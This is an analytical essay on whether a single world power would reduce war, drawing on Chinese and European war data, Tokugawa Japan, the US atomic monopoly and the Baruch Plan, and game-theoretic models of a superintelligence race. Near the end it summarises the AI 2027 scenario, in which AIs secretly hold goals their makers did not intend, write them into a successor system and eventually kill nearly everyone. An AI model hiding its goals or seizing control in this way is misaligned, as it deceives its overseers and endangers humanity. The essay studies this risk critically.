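| | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sovereign states, 1000–1799 | 1.5 | Nearly 85 | Dincecco and Wang |
| Major land conflicts, 1000–1799 | 1,468 | 856 | Dincecco and Wang |
| Commonest kind of conflict | Rebellion or civil war | Battle or siege between states | Dincecco and Wang |
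| Wars before 1750 with over 5 million deaths | 5 | 2 | Ko and colleagues |
| Tax per head in 1750, in grams of silver | 11.8 | 58.0 | Ko and colleagues |

Dincecco and Wang took their Chinese conflicts from a catalogue by the Nanjing Military Academy and their European ones from the works of two military historians. More than 65 per cent of the Chinese conflicts were internal. These internal conflicts, at least 950 of them, outnumber all the conflicts on the European list. Over a fifth of China's conflicts were rebellions that regional elites led against the emperor, and another 30 per cent were mass revolts. More than 80 per cent of the wars with outsiders were against steppe nomads.

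The proportions are more reliable than the totals, because one compiler may count a long revolt once while another counts each of its battles. China was also not united for the whole period, since the Song dynasty shared it with rival states in the north until 1279. Some of the contrast comes from how wars are classified, because a war between two provinces counts as internal but would not if they were separate kingdoms. Still, hundreds of revolts in a mostly united country suggest that a common ruler is not enough to bring peace.

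Scholars disagree about how often China was at war. Ko and colleagues, who use a different catalogue, conclude that war may have been less common there than in Europe. Dincecco and Wang find no such difference. They cite the historian Philip Hoffman, who calculated that early modern China fought interstate wars in 56 per cent of years, against 53 per cent for England and 52 per cent for France. But this is a comparison of all of China with single European countries. At least one European country was at war in almost every year, so unity probably did reduce the number of wars between states.

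Rule by a single power did not make war less deadly. The five Chinese wars in the table include the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, the Mongol invasions and the Manchu conquest of the seventeenth century, and in each a whole empire collapsed or nearly did. Ko and colleagues cite an estimate that China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million, between 1223 and 1292. The fall of the Mongols' own dynasty in the next century may have reduced the population by up to a quarter. After the fall of Rome, Europe had only one continent-wide population collapse, which was caused by the Black Death.

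Ko and colleagues call all death tolls from this period highly speculative. Collapsing states also stop counting their people, so official records can overstate losses. Those records show China's population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million in the third century, but the modern estimate Ko and colleagues prefer puts the low point at 23 million. They rely on orders of magnitude, and at that scale the contrast with Europe is probably real.

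### Why a single ruler may leave people less safe

Ko and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which a continent is a line, with people spread evenly along it and enemies attacking from one end or both. An army is strongest near the capital and weakens with distance. If too few people are safe, a revolution breaks out.

Suppose a ruler must protect 70 per cent of the population to prevent a revolution. Faced with a serious threat, an emperor who rules the whole line will protect exactly 70 per cent, because more soldiers would cost money without bringing in more tax. Two rival kings on the same line also have to arm against each other, and those armies may happen to protect 80 or 90 per cent of the people from outsiders. The kings waste money in quiet years, while the emperor can charge lower taxes and his population grows faster. But when a large invasion comes, more of his people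 are exposed.

A singleton would face no outsiders, so in the model its emperor would keep no army, because people revolt only when invaders threaten them and the state neither protects nor compensates them. Real subjects also revolt over religion, hunger and bad officials, and generals revolt to take the throne. All five of the great Chinese wars involved nomads or people of nomadic descent, so they are weak evidence about a world with no outsiders.

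The Taiping war of 1850–64 is better evidence. It was one of the deadliest wars in history, in a country that had almost no wars between states. Historians commonly put the deaths at 20 million or more, a toll of the same order as the First World War's. Most victims of wars like this died of hunger and disease. The rebel leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers took Nanjing in 1853 and held it for eleven years as the capital of a "Heavenly Kingdom". Foreign pressure had already weakened the ruling Qing dynasty, and Western officers later helped it, but this was mainly a war of Chinese subjects against their own government.

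The Qing ran out of money during the Taiping war and asked local landowners for help. Dincecco and Wang report that in return the government raised the quotas for state schools in their districts, which gave their sons a better chance of an official career. Landowners nearer the rebels gave more. They argue that a European king in such trouble might have had to concede a parliament, because he needed his rich subjects and they could move to a neighbouring country. They conclude that revolts strengthened autocracy in China, where the rich had nowhere else to go. The war also weakened central control, because provincial leaders raised their own armies to fight it, and many historians trace the break-up of China after 1912 partly to those armies.

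The same argument applies with more force to a singleton, which nobody could leave. Yet China's taxes were light, about a fifth of the European average per head in 1750. One explanation is that emperors could not control greedy tax collectors far from the capital, so they kept rates low to avoid revolts. If so, people were comfortable partly because their government was weak. A ruler with better records and faster messages would have less reason to keep taxes low.

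### Disarming Japan

Toyotomi Hideyoshi, a warlord of humble birth, reunited Japan after more than a century of civil war. In his 1591 *Letter to the Viceroy of the Indies*, he boasted to the Portuguese governor at Goa that he had put the nation's unity on a firm foundation. Part of that foundation was an edict of 1588 that forbade farmers to own swords, bows, spears or firearms. He openly explained that weapons made taxes harder to collect and encouraged uprisings. He also promised to use the metal for nails and bolts in a great statue of the Buddha, which he said would benefit the farmers in this life and the next.

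Samurai Archives' *Sword Hunt* reports that officials in one county of about 3,400 households collected 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 700 daggers and 160 spears, or roughly one weapon per household. The samurai, hereditary warriors who made up about 5 per cent of the population, came close to monopolising organised violence. Hideyoshi, who had risen through war himself, now prevented others from doing the same.

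With Japan at peace under his rule, Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea in 1592 on the way to China. In a memorandum to his nephew, he planned for the nephew to govern China, the Japanese emperor to move to the Chinese capital, and his subordinates to receive ten times their present holdings. The war devastated Korea and ended only after Hideyoshi's death in 1598. A singleton would have no foreign state to invade, but it would still have to find something for its armies to do.

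Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals at Sekigahara in 1600 and destroyed Hideyoshi's heirs at Osaka in 1615. After that, Japan's lords did not go to war with one another for about two and a half centuries. The shoguns could move a lord to another domain or take his land away. They also made the lords spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their families there as hostages. The bargaining model predicts such a peace under a strong enforcer, and this case is the best historical evidence that a strong enforcer can stop wars between its members.

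Revolts were rarer in Japan than in China, but in 1637 farmers and masterless samurai, many of them Christians, rose against heavy taxes and religious persecution in Shimabara and the nearby Amakusa islands. Perhaps 37,000 people took refuge in an abandoned castle. The shogunate sent more than 100,000 men, starved the defenders and killed nearly all of them in the spring of 1638. It then executed the lord whose misrule had helped cause the revolt. Rural protests remained common after that, but no other rebellion approached this scale until the regime's last years.

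In Japan, enforcement seems to have produced the peace, and the decline of the gun followed from it. The American essayist Noel Perrin drew a more hopeful lesson in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that Japan, which had made and used firearms on a huge scale in the sixteenth century, deliberately went back to the sword. He had nuclear weapons in mind, and thought Japan showed that people can choose to abandon an advanced weapon. Historians of Japan have disputed this. The shogunate restricted making and owning guns, but the lords kept theirs in store, villagers used large numbers to drive boar and deer from their crops, and both sides fired guns at Shimabara. These critics argue that military demand fell mainly because there was nobody left to fight, which fits the evidence better than Perrin's account.

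### Warriors without wars

The long peace left several hundred thousand samurai families with a military title and no war to fight. This makes Japan a rare test of Zweibelson's suggestion that war depends on shared belief and could disappear if people stopped holding that belief.

The philosopher Yamaga Sokō, born seven years after the fall of Osaka, asked what purpose the samurai served. In a passage translated in *Yamaga Sokō (1622-1685)*, he answered that they should set a moral example. He thought farmers, artisans and merchants were too busy working to fully practise the Way, the proper conduct of life. The samurai did no such work, so he should devote himself to duty and loyalty, and punish commoners who broke the moral rules. In practice, many samurai became officials. *The Taming of the Samurai*, an Art Gallery of South Australia page on the art of the period, describes their armour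 and swords as items of prestige and beauty.

In *Hagakure*, a collection of sayings from the early eighteenth century, Yamamoto Tsunetomo instead taught that the Way of the samurai is found in death and that a man who must choose between life and death should quickly choose death. Yamamoto had never been in a battle. When his lord died in 1700, the law forbade him to kill himself and follow him, so he became a monk. For him, death in war had become a mental exercise. Few people read *Hagakure* at the time, though, so it is poor evidence of what most samurai thought.

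The sociologist Eiko Ikegami offers the fullest account of the change in her 1995 book, *The Taming of the Samurai*. According to a review by Steele (1996), she argued that the samurai's idea of honour changed because the state took over the right to use violence. Honour had come from fighting and personal performance, but now came more from self-discipline, rank and service to an organisation. The samurai still kept an older pride in their independence, which could set them against authority. Steele admires the book's attention to change over time but warns that theory outweighs historical insight, and that the book relies on familiar texts and other scholars' work to cover nearly seven centuries.

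The old and new ideas came into conflict in a famous case. In 1701 the lord of Akō drew his sword on an official in the shogun's castle, and the shogunate ordered him to kill himself within a day. In 1703 forty-seven of his former retainers killed the official in revenge. Tucker recounts in *Yamaga Sokō's Seikyō yōroku* that the government judged the vendetta a crime. Wendt expects a world state to treat violence between its members in much the same way. The public came to see the vendetta differently, and plays about the forty-seven turned them into heroes.

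Critics blamed Sokō's teaching for the killings, and later admirers praised it for the same reason. Tucker finds the evidence for this link circumstantial at best. Sokō spent only seven months in Akō during his eight years as the family's instructor, and Ōishi Kuranosuke, who led the forty-seven, was only a boy when Sokō later lived there in exile. The legend was still influential, and by the early twentieth century Japanese leaders were using Sokō's samurai philosophy to promote militarism and loyalty to the emperor. In 1873 the government had introduced conscription, which armed farmers' sons again, and by 1905 Japan had defeated both China and Russia.

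Two and a half centuries of peace changed what war meant to the samurai, a class of professional warriors. War became a subject for study and a source of status, and few of them had any experience of it. But the belief in war survived, and Japan's leaders revived it within a generation of facing armed rivals again. The case supports Zweibelson's view that ideas of war can change, but it suggests that the change lasts only as long as the power that enforces the peace.

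### Whether unity held back growth

Modern economic growth began in a divided Europe. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel points out that Rome had ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's people, but after it fell no power ever ruled more than about a fifth. He calls this lasting absence of empire the single most important precondition for modern growth and the Industrial Revolution.

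Competition could help in several ways. A thinker in trouble with one government could flee to another, and rulers who wanted an advantage over their neighbours paid for better weapons and longer voyages. China sent great fleets into the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century, but a single court had the power to end the programme for the whole country, and it used that power. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, notes that Scheidel treats these voyages as a textbook case of a monopolist's decision. China's own history also offers some support through the historian Kenneth Chase's finding, cited by Turchin (2020) in *The Great Escape*, that gunpowder weapons developed fast when China was divided and stalled when it was united. This comparison is more persuasive than the one with Europe because it holds much of the geography and culture constant.

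A serious objection is that other regions were divided too. Turchin mentions that southern India and Southeast Asia, like western Europe, did not keep producing large empires, yet the Industrial Revolution did not begin in either. Scheidel could answer that division was a precondition, not a sufficient cause, but then something else has to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Europe. The economic historian Joel Mokyr points to Europe's common culture, which let scholars in rival states read and correct one another. Koyama, who finds Scheidel fairly persuasive, adds that nobody can yet say how much political division mattered and that most research compares Europe only with China.

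Ko and colleagues suggest that population losses also slowed China's progress. Before printed manuals and computers, much technical knowledge existed only in people's heads, so a country that lost a third of its people also lost skills. Some historians think that China came close to industrialising in the fourteenth century. If repeated collapse held it back, a singleton that never collapsed might avoid the problem, but a stable singleton would make stagnation permanent if the cause was a lack of competition. We cannot tell from China's history which explanation is right, because unity and the danger of collapse went together.

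### How the two orders ended

Unity in China may have depended partly on having an enemy. Ko and colleagues tested this with some two thousand years of data, divided into decades. Each additional nomadic attack in a decade was associated with a rise of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long-run probability that China was united, and the average decade had 2.5 attacks. They argue that this was because small frontier states could not afford the defence that a large empire could. A singleton would have no such enemy, so it would be safe from invasion but would lack one of the forces that kept reuniting China.

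Individual dynasties were much shorter-lived than the empire. After the Han, none ruled the whole country for as long as three hundred years. Judging by the death tolls, the handover from one dynasty to the next was often the most dangerous time. Under a single world government, people would have nowhere to escape such a struggle.

In Japan the threat came from inside as well as outside. After Sekigahara the Tokugawa cut the lands of the Mōri family, the lords of Chōshū, to about a quarter of their former value. According to Tucker, the domain's resentment lasted for generations and drew it to Sokō's teachings, partly because people associated them with defiance of Tokugawa law. In 1853 American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate could not drive them away. Yoshida Shōin, a Chōshū teacher of Sokō's philosophy, tried to stow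 away on one of Perry's ships in 1854 and went to prison for it. He later taught several of the men who led the new imperial government after Chōshū and its allies overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

A real singleton would face no outsider like Perry, and a regime as stable as the shogunate might have lasted much longer without him. But it was the Tokugawa's own subjects who defeated them in battle, with a grievance more than 250 years old and armies that the shoguns had allowed the domains to keep. The shoguns could not watch every domain or keep modern weapons out of Chōshū's hands, and technologies that could make rule permanent would matter most for these tasks.

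## A state with a decisive weapon: the atomic monopoly and the race to superintelligence

Unlike the Tokugawa shoguns, the only state with a decisive weapon could stop others from getting one by using it or threatening to use it. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not become a singleton. Some strategists now expect superintelligence to give one state a much larger advantage, so it matters why the atomic monopoly did not lead to a single world power.

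### From a decisive advantage to a singleton

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. He argues that an AI project's chance of gaining one depends heavily on how fast machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the leader was often only months or a few years ahead. The Soviet Union launched a satellite about four months before the United States and tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If the leap to superintelligence takes a week, a lead of a few months would leave one project alone with it, whereas several projects would probably make the leap together if it takes twenty years.

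A power with such an advantage would still have to decide to use it. It has a motive to do so, since an unused lead fades as rivals catch up. But Bostrom gives several reasons why human leaders might hold back. People value extra resources less the more they have, so a state would not normally stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much, though the expected amount of land is the same. Leaders may settle for a position that is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the gain, or doubt that the plan would work. Members of a ruling group may fear that a smaller clique will turn the new power against them. Even a successful conquest is also expensive.

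Bostrom doubts that these considerations would restrain a superintelligent machine as much. He thinks it plausible that a power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would form a singleton. He compares this to the American atomic monopoly, which he thinks the United States could have used in two ways. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and destroyed, or threatened to destroy, any foreign nuclear programme. Or it could have traded its monopoly for a strong world government with sole control of nuclear weapons and no national vetoes. Both ideas had supporters at the time.

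### How strong the monopoly was

The American arsenal was much smaller than most people then believed.

| Year | American bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Atomic bombing of Japan; Stalin orders a crash programme |
| 1946 | 9 | The United States offers international control; the first Soviet reactor starts |
| 1947 | 13 | President Truman learns how few bombs he has |
| 1948 | 50 | The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
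| 1949 | 170 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb on 29 August |

The US government later declassified these figures. Older independent estimates are higher, at 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one of the early bombs, and through 1948 the air force had only about thirty aircraft that could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the current war plan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender, and they expected the Red Army would still be able to overrun much of western Europe. Their judgement is plausible, because the Soviet Union had recently lost some 27 million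 people in its war with Germany and still won.

The monopoly did not give the United States much power to coerce the Soviet Union either. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin continued the blockade for another ten months. Bostrom says only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to achieve one. The Harmon report suggests that it had a monopoly without a decisive advantage, at least until about 1949.

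### The Baruch Plan

American officials tried to trade the monopoly for international control. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, published a report by a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied many of its ideas. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail because the materials and plants that produce atomic power can also be used to make bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at the intentions behind legal activity.

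The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving the harmless work to nations. Mining uranium independently would itself break the rules, so inspectors would not need to judge why someone was doing it. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs and perhaps a year in which to respond. The report proposed no penalties and relied on this balance for safety.

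Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, and Baruch took it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added "condign punishment" for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban the bomb and require its owners to destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would follow. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union later vetoed it in the Security Council.

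The Soviet Union had good reasons to refuse. It would have had to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Countries friendly to the United States would have outnumbered those friendly to the Soviet Union on the new Authority. Foreign inspectors would have learned how weak the Soviet Union was after the war. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, in the middle of the talks. Gromyko's alternative had the same commitment problem in reverse, since the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

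Even a fairer plan might have failed, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and had begun a crash programme in August 1945. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that a dangerous new technology can win broad support for radical schemes, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". Some Americans backed the plan because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it and take the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that secrecy probably did harm, that scientists needed more political skill, and that policy looked more like muddling through than grand strategy. The failure counts somewhat against Bostrom's gentler route, since the offer came from a state with a real monopoly, months after Hiroshima, though one failed negotiation cannot show what would have succeeded.

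The Authority would not have been a singleton in any case. It could have stopped a nuclear rival from arising, but it would not have controlled taxes, borders or ordinary armies.

### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for campaigning against the First World War. After Hiroshima he concluded that only a world authority with a monopoly of major weapons could prevent a nuclear war, and that the United States should use its lead to create one while it could. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, he favoured pressing the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war, though he expected Stalin to give way.

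Newspapers reported a talk Bertrand Russell gave at Westminster School in November 1948 as a call to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Russell protested that he had only described the choices. For some years he denied ever having favoured a threat of war, but in a 1959 BBC interview with John Freeman he admitted that he had and said he did not repent. His defenders point out that he wanted an ultimatum, not a surprise attack. The two are different, but an ultimatum works only if the other side believes the threat, and whoever issues it must be ready for a refusal.

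In 1947 the United States had 13 unassembled bombs to back the threat. Stalin may have had some idea of this, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing American production figures to Soviet intelligence. Russell also thought war was nearly certain once both sides had the bomb. No nuclear war has happened since, which counts against "nearly certain" but not against the view that the risk was high.

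### Why no singleton formed

The shortage of bombs probably explains why the United States did not attack in the first three years, but not why it held back afterwards. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. In 1955 it had about 2,400 against roughly 200, and the Soviet Union still had only a limited ability to hit American cities. If the shortage had been the main restraint, the danger of an American attack should have peaked in these years.

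American officials considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected a preventive attack because it would probably not force a surrender and because many Americans would find it repugnant. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately wondered whether the United States had a duty to start a war at the best moment, but by the end of 1954 his official policy ruled out preventive war.

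The dangers and burdens of a preventive war explain much of this restraint. The Red Army could have retaliated against western Europe, and the United States had cut its forces from 12 million to about 1.5 million in two years. In 1954, Eisenhower asked his officers what they would do after a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. One round of bombing would only have delayed a Soviet bomb. To remain the sole nuclear power, the United States would have had to inspect or attack every industrial country indefinitely, including Britain, which began its own programme in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952.

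Moral restraint is harder to separate from cost, because the same act was both horrifying and expensive, but there is some direct evidence of it. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. He told his cabinet that he did not like the idea of killing another 100,000 people, including "all those kids".

Poor intelligence helped remove any sense of urgency. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. But American leaders did not attack after they learned of the test either, so ignorance can be only part of the explanation.

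These are much the same reasons that Bostrom lists, and in the 1950s cost and restraint seem to have mattered most. The case is weaker evidence of how a state would act if it could win quickly and cheaply, without killing millions of people. Although the bomb could not make such a victory possible, superintelligence might, for example by disabling an enemy's weapons before anyone could fire them. That would remove several of the reasons for restraint at once.

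### Why a rival might attack first

A state that expects to lose everything once its rival has superintelligence has a reason to act before then. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, build a theory of deterrence on this incentive. They distinguish two advantages a state could gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly", which is very close to a decisive strategic advantage, would defeat nuclear deterrence too and let the winner decide every rival's fate.

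Rivals would have reason to fear the project because the state could use its superintelligence to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to threaten sabotage, escalating from covert interference with AI training to attacks on data centres. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear what would provoke each level of response, build data centres far from cities, and let others see enough of what happens inside those centres.

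*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, disputes nearly every step of the doctrine. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In its view, spies could not measure a rival's progress well enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also prevent the attack, so the threat gives states a reason to move faster. The researcher considers the doctrine profoundly destabilising.

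The historical record only partly supports the sabotage theory. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. States have considered such attacks on stronger opponents but held back. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did so. (They also write that Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes, which oversimplifies his ultimatum.) Covert interference seems much more likely than open attack, but it is less likely to stop a determined government.

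A state competing to become a singleton increases the fear that makes states strike early, so it raises the risk of war that a singleton's supporters hope to reduce.

### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for racing to build superintelligence by granting its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Such an advantage requires both a way to stop a nuclear power from retaliating and a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains.

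But if China understands all this, it has every reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival could be unaware of what is at stake, but this contradicts the assumption that China understands it. The project could stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival could believe it might win, but then the race is close and victory is uncertain. A machine able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its makers if they lost control of it, and haste makes losing control more likely. Even if the machine stayed under control, it might give its owners too much power at home for democracy to survive.

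Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if the other stops, and races only from fear that it will not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspection is more useful in a trust dilemma because it can reassure each side that the other has stopped. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would look quite different from civilian AI and would not form part of the wider economy. This seems to be their weakest premise. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and train them with much the same chips and methods that a military project would use. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants faced the same difficulty with uranium, which has both civilian and military uses.

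### A game with four outcomes

Which dilemma applies depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between two states, each of which either races or pauses. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so with *W* = 1 the winner takes everything. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its machine, in which case both states lose *C*. A state that pauses and wins runs no such risk.

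A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*],

where *s* is its own safety level and *t* its rival's. Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything, and that capability largely decides who wins (in the model, an uncertainty of 0.1). Racing against a state that pauses then raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formula gives these payoffs:

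| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state, if both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A state that races while the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| A state that pauses while the other races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Each state, if both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| Name of this "world" | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |

With *C* = 1, a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe victory is good. Each state gains by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 0.28 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both paused. With *C* = 4, a state prefers to pause if the other pauses, but pausing alone is the worst outcome, so it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. With *C* = 10, each would pause even if the other raced. For evenly matched states, these incentives change at about *C* = 1.6 and *C* = 8.9.

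The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state has a clear lead, which makes the leader more careful and its rival more reckless. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike, and *C* = 2. The leader does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state does best to race, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

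Making victory less valuable also helps. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once *C* passes about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect. The belief that the winner will rule the world therefore helps drive the race.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their game has only one move and two players. It also has no option to sabotage a rival. A more important limitation here is that when both states pause, one of them still wins safely and collects the full advantage. The model's "moratorium" is therefore a careful race, and with *W* = 1 it could still end in a singleton. Similarly, the article describes the uncertainty term as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but the formula always produces a winner. The model is good evidence that self-interest does not always favour racing, but weak evidence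 about a true ban.

Roussel and colleagues argue from expert warnings, opinion polls and government summits that leaders now see a higher *C* than they did in 2023. They may be right about the public, but governments have not behaved like players in Safe Harmony. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of game models for RAND, Root (2026) reaches a similarly conditional result, that shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned machines could create the conditions for cooperation.

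### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Much of this depends on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways it might. Better sensors and analysis might make the ocean "transparent" and reveal missile submarines. AI might find every mobile launcher on land. A much better missile defence could stop any missiles that survived the first attack, and elaborate deceptions could confuse the other side's leaders about whether an attack was happening.

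Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more sceptical in their *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They examine whether AI could help a state destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, disable its command systems or intercept its missiles, and conclude that AI is unlikely to give any state enough confidence to strike first. The attacker would have to succeed almost completely on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers more often or build more of them.

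An attacker needs a very high success rate to destroy all of a country's launchers. Suppose the country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.3 per cent against each. One surviving submarine may carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

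The best reason to doubt the sceptics is that the calculation assumes each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. A technique that exposed one submarine might expose them all, and a cyberattack that cut leaders off from their forces could disable every launcher at once. A superintelligence would presumably look for such shared weaknesses, and it might also find something nobody has thought of. In the sceptics' favour, the RAND analyst Edward Geist argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side hiding its forces more than the side looking for them, because it can generate false signals.

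On present evidence, a disarming strike looks very difficult for a state whose lead is short and whose opponent is also improving. It looks less difficult if one side has superintelligence for years and the other does not. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls the hope of permanent dominance a mirage. But some influential people hold that hope, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written of an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The race is dangerous whoever is right because, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out, a state that merely fears for its deterrent may build more weapons or put them on higher alert.

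### A singleton made by treaty

Rivals might build a singleton together if they could neither win safely nor trust each other to stop. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, imagines this in one of its two endings. The United States and China each have a superintelligent system and a fast-growing robot army, and come close to war. Their AIs then negotiate a peace treaty. Under its terms, the AIs design a new system, Consensus-1, to uphold the treaty, and both countries replace their own systems with it on hardware that would reveal tampering.

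In principle, this solves the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Both sides can switch over at the same time, so neither has to disarm first. Neither side can break the agreement if it later grows stronger, because it no longer has an advanced AI of its own. If both armies depended on the joint system, no rival could threaten it. The treaty would determine whether the system also controlled taxes and territory, so Consensus-1 could be a full singleton or only a very powerful police force.

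In the scenario, both of the AIs that draw up the treaty have secretly acquired goals that their makers did not intend, and they write those goals into their successor, Consensus-1. Governments celebrate the end of the arms race while Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. This is fiction, so it cannot show how likely such a betrayal is. But it does identify a real weakness of a treaty that only the machines understand, which is that people cannot read the terms and object to them, as diplomats could with the Baruch Plan in 1946.

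AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since proposed a different plan. *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The major powers would also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing power. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence for ever but can slow it until the world is ready. Unlike *AI 2027*, which has one joint enforcer, this plan keeps several powers able to stop one another. It aims to avoid a decisive advantage altogether, but it depends on a threat that critics of MAIM consider hard to carry out.

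### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

Real diplomacy has been far more modest than either scenario. At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not specifically about machines that outperform humans. The two sides also promised faster work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

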